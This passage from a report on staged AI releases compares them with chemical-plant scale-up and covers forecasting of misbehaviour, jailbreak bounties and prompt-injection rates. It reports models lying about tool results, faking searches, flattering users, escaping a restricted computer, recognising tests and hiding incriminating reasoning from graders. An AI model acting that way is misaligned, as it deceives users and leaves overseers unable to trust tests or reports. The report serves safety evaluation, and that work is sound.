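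OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Twenty trusted organisations could help check the effect on normal work, since their staff would notice if the model refused to help them repair a program. They could show little about misuse, because they were unlikely to attempt it. To test the safeguards against misuse, OpenAI relied on hired experts and on automated attacks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time.

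General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The company planned to reduce unnecessary blocking as it learned from real use. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* reports that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the models since the preview, and that the company did not respond to a request for more information. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the 20 partners had tried the system that was released.

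### A browser agent with 1,000 users

Anthropic ran a more open trial in August 2025, offering Claude for Chrome, an AI agent that works inside a web browser, to 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list. The agent could click buttons and fill in forms for its user. Its main weakness was *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. For example, a malicious email might tell it to delete the user's other messages.

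Anthropic published figures for this risk when it announced the pilot. Its testers had tried 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. At 11.2%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said it would expand access as the safeguards improved, and that November it opened the agent to all subscribers on its most expensive plans.

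These figures are more informative than a statement that the safeguards are robust, but they came from attacks that Anthropic staged before the pilot, not from the 1,000 users' experience. The pilot could show which websites confused the agent and which tasks users gave it, but it was less likely to show how often criminals would attack the agent, because few would write malicious web pages for an agent with only 1,000 users.

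### Releases in autumn 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI gave it first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it "in the coming days", while access to its strongest hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

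The planned wait for a model in the highest risk category was thus a few days, while the wait for GPT-5.6, which was in a lower category, had been 13 days. A head start of a few days helps only with flaws that companies can fix in that time. In June Anthropic had said that the slow part of the job was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement it had introduced with Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October the company also divided its programme for security professionals into three access tiers.

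Restricted access has therefore become a permanent product as well as a step towards general release. A chemical company builds a pilot plant to learn from it and expects to move on to the next stage. Anthropic does not need to move the vetted users of Mythos 5.2 to another version, and may never offer their version to the public. Their experience can still help Anthropic judge the underlying model, but it does not test the safeguards that everyone else depends on.

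### What grows at each stage

The table matches each AI stage with the closest stage in a plant's development. The matches are approximate, particularly for outside testing, which most resembles a trial in which engineers use the worst feed they can find.

| AI stage | Closest plant stage | What grows in the plant | What grows for the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Bench run | Little; engineers test single steps | Staff, and the real tasks they give the model |
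| Outside testers | Trial with the worst feed | Range of impurities | Hours of attack, and the attackers' skill |
| Selected partners | Pilot plant | Size of vessels, number of connected steps | Organisations, such as 50 and then 200 |
| Limited preview | Demonstration plant | Equipment size, length of run | Ordinary customers, such as the first 1,000 browser users |
| Growing share of traffic | Ramp-up after start-up | Feed rate | Requests per hour |
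| General release | Commercial plant | Output, up to the design rate | All users, including attackers |

Engineers scale up a plant by building larger equipment at each stage. A reactor a thousandth of the size holds a thousandth of the explosive liquid, so an early accident does less damage. An AI model, however, has essentially its full capability from the first test. A version of Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted computer during Anthropic's internal testing, the stage that corresponds to a bench run.

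AI developers can test a large model directly, so they don't have to predict its behaviour from a smaller one, which is the main problem engineers face when scaling up a plant. But keeping the number of users small limits only how often things can go wrong, and a serious accident can still happen with a single user or in a single session.

People can get more out of the same model by giving it more computing time, better tools or helpers. GPT-5.6, for example, launched with an "ultra" mode in which several copies of the model work together on one task. A preview without such a mode would test the same weights but a less capable system.

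The other important difference is that engineers can deliberately put bad feed through a pilot plant, while AI developers choose partners they trust. Anthropic's partners had to meet security requirements and agree to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, and OpenAI gave its partners' names to the government. Both companies thus excluded the people most likely to cause harm after general release.

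Twenty organisations would be a small sample even if OpenAI had chosen them at random. If none of them had a problem that depends on the kind of organisation using the model, the zero-failure bound on the share of organisations that would have it is 14%. For 200 organisations, the bound is 1.5%. Because the companies chose their partners, both bounds are too low for any problem that is rarer among careful organisations with expert staff.

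Anthropic's partner stage also had a purpose that a pilot plant does not have. On its *Project Glasswing* page, the company describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". If defenders repair enough software before criminals get similar models, a later general release will do less damage, even if the partners' experience doesn't show how the public will behave. The head start should be judged by how many of the serious flaws the partners have fixed, not by how many weeks pass without an incident.

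### Whether the gates had pass criteria

None of the company announcements about these releases gives a test result that would have stopped the model from moving to the next stage. Anthropic calls its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview a "coarse go/no-go check" and lists the tests, but not the results that would have meant "no-go". It announced that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough, but did not say how robust they had to be. OpenAI explained what it hoped to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview, but not how many jailbreaks or wrongly blocked requests would have delayed general release.

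Both companies publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below its "critical" level partly because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and parts of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. This test is fairly concrete. GPT-6 Astra crossed the threshold, and OpenAI still released it, but restricted who got the model first and who could use its strongest hacking abilities.

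Anthropic's thresholds leave more room for interpretation. One concerns models that could "significantly help" skilled teams to create new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic admits that this wording, read literally, already covers Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such teams more productive in general. It decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold as intended and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of a separate judgement about its hacking abilities, not because of this policy. A model can therefore be acceptable under the published thresholds and still be too dangerous, in the developer's view, for general release.

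The government's criteria are no clearer to outsiders. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the executive order gives no specifics on safety testing. Its benchmarks, which are to be classified, will identify which models score highly enough to be covered by the framework. The order does not set a score that would allow a model to leave the process.

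There are arguments for leaving some of this to judgement. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's established tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits, so the company had to rely more on experts' opinions and staff reports. Publishing a detailed description of a safeguard test might also help people defeat the safeguard. But a developer could publish the required result without publishing the attacks. For example, it could require that testers of a stated standard attack the safeguards for 5,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, that the safeguards block no more than 2% of harmless security requests, and that the count of hours restart after any change to the classifiers. These numbers are illustrative, but a developer should settle its own before the trial starts, as with a plant's demonstration run.

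## Predicting behaviour in general use from limited traffic

AI developers now have their own version of the engineers' scale-up calculation. They use a sample of conversations or test questions to estimate how often the model will misbehave when millions of people use it. A run with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, whereas these methods give an estimate that the developer can check after release.

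### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the five steps of OpenAI's deployment simulations.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
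3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and writes fixed instructions that tell an AI grader how to recognise each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast, which the developer then freezes.
5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

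Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for train times to Lyon, got an answer, and then asked for a cheap hotel. The new model receives the whole exchange but writes only the reply about the hotel. The developer learns how the model handles a realistic request, but not what the person would have typed next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

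They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violence, and nine involved conduct such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work. They left out business customers, OpenAI staff, anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of the traffic.

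GPT-5.4 is the fairest test, because the forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team therefore could not have fitted the new forecasts to the outcome, but anyone deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts.

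### How good the forecasts were

The table compares the April forecasts with the real rates for six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
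| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the releases. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, and it rose when the simulation had predicted a fall.

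Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs (20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases). This is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

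The team also checked whether the simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard set of hard test prompts, which are real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These covered nine kinds of harmful content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the hard prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model scored perfectly, so the prompts gave no direction. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

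The assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 was harder to beat. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better overall on the statistical score the team chose in advance. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI argues that large changes are the most important to predict, which is true, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. A developer that sees a predicted tripling has to decide whether to believe it, and OpenAI concedes that occasional large errors make this difficult.

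### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release and had GPT-5.4 redo its own replies in its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the setting. To measure the effect of changed conversations, they compared this second simulation with the original, in which GPT-5.4 had continued GPT-5.2's conversations.

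The largest errors came mainly from the setting or, in plant-test terms, from fidelity more than feed. If the setting had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem it has since fixed.

This is encouraging, because OpenAI can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will type. But the GPT-5 models were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Such a jump could also change what people ask for, and old conversations wouldn't reflect that change. Even for the same model, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than between releases, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

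Tools make a realistic setting harder to build. An AI agent that edits files or sends requests over a network may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI instead uses a second model to simulate the tools. When this model had only basic information, a judge comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulation for real work 11.6% of the time. When it had the original code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

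OpenAI now uses simulations of this kind when it releases models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about how Astra behaves on the company's own programming work, but the public's tasks may be different.

Outsiders without access to a company's private conversations can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly good for conversations with much older models. However, WildChat users were also talking to OpenAI's models, so the method may work less well for other companies.

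### What a million conversations can miss

The automated audit in step 3 would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit finds rarer problems.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. In a week with a billion conversations, it would happen about 100 times. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that it still needs deliberate attacks and targeted tests for rare, serious failures.

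Some failures also develop over a long session, so simulating one reply may miss them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI discovered this when a limited group of staff used the model, and then paused their access.

### Forecasting from near misses

Because a language model's replies are partly random, developers can learn about rare failures by sampling many replies to the same request instead of waiting for a failure in use. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may agree to it on the thousandth attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when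 they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

So each request has its own probability of drawing a harmful answer, even if the model has refused it every time so far. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the *elicitation probability*, *p*. They measure it for a small set of requests and forecast how high it will be for the riskiest request in a much larger set. To do this, they convert each *p* to a score that rises with it:

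*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of requests that score higher than *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that log *S* will be close to a straight line among the highest scores:

log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. One request in *n* will exceed the score at which *S* equals 1/*n*, which is

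*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

They then convert this score back into a probability.

The line has a simple meaning if we write each probability as 10 to the power −*k*. Every time the number of requests grows tenfold, *k* shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of working (*k* = 6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (*k* = 4). Then *k* falls by a third at each step:

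| Number of requests | *k* | Chance that the riskiest one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer that tried 1,000 requests and received no harmful answers could forecast that, among a million requests, one request would produce a harmful answer about once in every 15 attempts.

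Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, with 100,000 computer-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

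In most of these tests, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In that test, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

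The forecast assumes that the requests in the test are of the same kinds as those after release. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested this kind of forecast on real user messages marked as toxic, predicting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 2,050, and the result was about 60 times too low.

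A likely reason is that some risky kinds of message are too rare to appear in the test. If one message in 100 million is of such a kind, a test of a million will probably include none, while ten billion messages after release will include about 100. The line then describes only the more common kinds of message. T2's chemist had the same problem, because measuring the intended reaction could not have predicted the second one.

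Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models to make the risk follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, one of them a game where the model had to protect a password. It also reduced the worst-case risk. An engineer might likewise choose a slightly more expensive reactor because its behaviour is easier to predict at full size.

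### Making rare failures common on purpose

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to make rare failures easier to measure. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's failure rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The technique matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

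They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes. After another model had reworded the question 25 times, one version had a 19% chance of getting a harmful answer. A precise failure rate for one wording can therefore be almost useless for predicting how often the model will fail when thousands of people ask the same question in their own words.

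In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how often a model fails, using versions of the model from before and after safety training. They reverse the effect of the training until failures are common, count them, and use the count to calculate the trained model's failure rate. In one case, they tested how often a model wrote code that could leak a password through its timing. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, which was not enough to estimate the rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. They needed about 1,000 labelled answers to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

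Like engineers' accelerated tests, both methods can mislead if the altered conditions change how things fail. Reichherzer and colleagues found that when code could fail in several ways, the altered model did not always reproduce all of them, and importance sampling sometimes gave estimates that were far off. Their alternative, which extends a line from the altered model back to the original, avoided the largest errors. Both methods also require access to a model's inner workings, so outsiders can use them only on models with published weights.

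### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real users. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when the task was an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

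Besides recognising tests when asked, models bring up testing unprompted. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned how people would grade or monitor it in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

A language model responds to text, and the text of a test often contains clues that it is a test. A developer can therefore copy every technical detail of the product and still get behaviour that it would not see after release. A chemical reactor can't have this problem. Human operators may take more care when an inspector is watching, but the chemicals will react in the same way during a test as in normal operation if engineers reproduce conditions such as temperature, pressure and composition.

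Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

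This has already made some safety tests hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned too often that it was being tested. Transformer reported that the evaluation group Apollo Research found low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra, but said these rates "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, given how often the model recognised tests.

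Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem because the messages come from real users. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But in that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and the older model's style may be noticeable. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seemed depended partly on which model had written it, even after they replaced the last nine messages. OpenAI could check for this effect by repeating its comparison with a new model continuing an older model's conversations.

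The graders have a related weakness because they read the model's reasoning as well as its reply when judging the nine kinds of misbehaviour that involve conduct. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders in the WildChat experiment, the average error for these kinds rose only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could have been due to chance. But those models were not trying to hide anything, and a model that deliberately wrote misleading reasoning could fool a grader more than missing reasoning would.

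### The GPT-4o update

A trial with real people, the real product and a model that behaves normally can still mislead the developer if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

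According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's automated tests. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

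Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. When the company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, it relied on the results.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

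The A/B test worked as designed, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Someone who is told that a reckless plan is brilliant may well give the answer a thumbs-up. More users would have made the result more precise and OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a larger demonstration plant would not help a chemical company that judged a new fuel only by its colour.

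The training made this worse. The update had introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If training teaches a model to win approval at the expense of good advice, that fault will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

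OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked good separately. It had tested many of them independently, much as engineers might test each pump and valve before connecting them. It then tested the combined model, but not for this fault.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain models early and give direct feedback, which could reveal problems that thumbs-up ratings miss. By 2026 its deployment simulations also covered a related fault, encouraging emotional dependence, but they forecast only a third of the real rate for GPT-5.4.

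## Users who change their behaviour after release

OpenAI's deployment simulations replay what people said to an older model, so they work best when people will say much the same things to the new one. Engineers make a similar assumption about the material fed into a plant. They can usually defend it because, although wood may arrive wet or dirty, its condition does not change in response to the plant's equipment. People do change their behaviour in response to a new AI system. They try tasks the old one could not do, they stop checking answers that are usually right, and a few of them look for a way around whatever blocked them last time.

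A trial with enough kinds of feed or user can cover ordinary variation, but not requests that people will think of only because the system has been released. Inputs after release can therefore differ from trial inputs even if the developer picked the trial's users at random from the whole public.

### When the inputs depend on the system

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a mathematical account of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the extra interest makes them more likely to default. RAND's warning about firms that had already corrected their cost estimates concerned the same kind of effect.

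In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of cases, *D*. Perdomo and colleagues replace *D* with *D*(*θ*), the distribution of cases that appears once people are using the model with settings *θ*. The quantity to minimise is then

PR(*θ*) = the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

where *ℓ* is the model's error on a single case. The settings appear twice in this formula because a change to the model alters both its answers and the cases it has to deal with. A test on old data measures the new model's error on cases that the old model attracted.

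Developers often cope by retraining. They release a model, collect the new cases, train the next version on them and release that. A *stable point* is a model that retraining would leave unchanged, because it is already the best model for the cases its own release produces.

Suppose that 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at the basic interest rate, and that every percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest enough to add half a point to the real default rate. The bank updates its prediction each year:

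| Year | Predicted default rate | Real default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 19.4% |
| Stable point | 20% | 20% |

The first prediction would have passed a test on old records perfectly, because 10% of borrowers defaulted before the bank began using it. The stable point, 10% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20%, is not good for anyone, because twice as many people default as would have at the basic rate.

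The gap between prediction and stable point halves every year in this example. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is the most that the cases can shift for a given change in the model, *γ* is the minimum curvature of the error as the settings change, and *β* limits how fast the error's slope can change with the settings or the data. If the bank measures error by squaring the difference between prediction and outcome, *γ* and *β* are equal, so *ε* has to be less than 1. In the table, *ε* is 0.5. If every predicted point added 1.2 points to the real rate, the predictions would climb from 10% to 22%, 36% and 54%, and keep climbing until everybody defaulted.

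Sometimes there is no stable point. For example, attackers might have two methods, and a developer's filter might be able to block only one at a time. If each month the developer blocks the method attackers used the month before, and the attackers switch to the other, the filter never stops the current attacks. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple mathematical example of the same pattern, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

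Their result is too optimistic for chatbots in one respect: it assumes that the same model would draw the same cases whenever it was released. Real users learn, so the cases can shift even if the developer changes nothing. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models users as responding to the model's predictions instead of its internal settings, which is closer to how people experience a chatbot. But it also looks for a stable point by repeated retraining.

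### What testers found before Fable 5's release

Attackers react to a system deliberately, so they are the hardest users to represent in a trial. Anthropic put a lot of work into representing them before it released Claude Fable 5. Its bug bounty reported more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but the model's system card shows that the number of hours is an estimate and that most of the testing was on a different model.

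| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two for single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
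| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | About ten days | Jailbreaks for a few tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of mostly simple tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic acknowledges several limits. The bounty hunters could not automate their attacks as criminals might. The private competition was short, and its identity checks reduced the number of participants. The safeguards on Opus 4.8 were not identical to those on Fable 5.

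The government testers got further in a few days than the bounty hunters did in about 1,000 hours. The institute warned against using its interim results to rank Fable 5's safeguards, but they do suggest that an hour of expert attack is very different from an hour of amateur attack. Counting hours is a reasonable way to measure a demonstration plant's run because the plant's equipment does not learn to exploit weak points, as attackers can.

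Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

### From 1,000 hours to 100,000

By the 3/*n* rule, the bounty result still allows up to 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, so another 100,000 hours of attempts could produce 300. The public could easily put in that many hours if 10,000 people tried for ten hours each.

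The true rate may be much lower, but a 1,000-hour trial can hardly tell one low rate from another:

| True rate of finds | Chance of none in a 1,000-hour trial | Chance of at least one in the next 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 hours | 5% | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 99.9% | 10% |

Real attackers may do better than these figures suggest, because they read about one another's failures and some will be better equipped than the bounty hunters.

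The number of jailbreaks found matters less than the number of accidents does. A person who finds a jailbreak can post it, and thousands of people can then use it without any skill, whereas a leak in one plant does not cause leaks in others. The more important factors are how soon somebody finds the first jailbreak, how fast it spreads, and how long the developer takes to block it.

A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in the summer of 2026 takes this into account. It grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. A technique that a trusted tester keeps secret scores zero on the last measure, and a published one gets the maximum. Publication can therefore make a jailbreak more severe immediately, with no change to the model. A jailbreak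 can also become less severe as other tools gain the same abilities. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that makes a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

The 300 finds are an upper limit, and far fewer are known. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which later introduced the successor model, reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the highest grade, for Fable 5. This is better evidence than the bounty because it covers the period of public use. It is still incomplete, since a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to hide it.

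### Four days in June

Within two days of Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and had been a partner in the restricted release of Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials.

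On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening it imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came with no earlier sign that the government saw the model as a threat to national security.

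### How serious the bypass was

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but said it "should be easily resolved".

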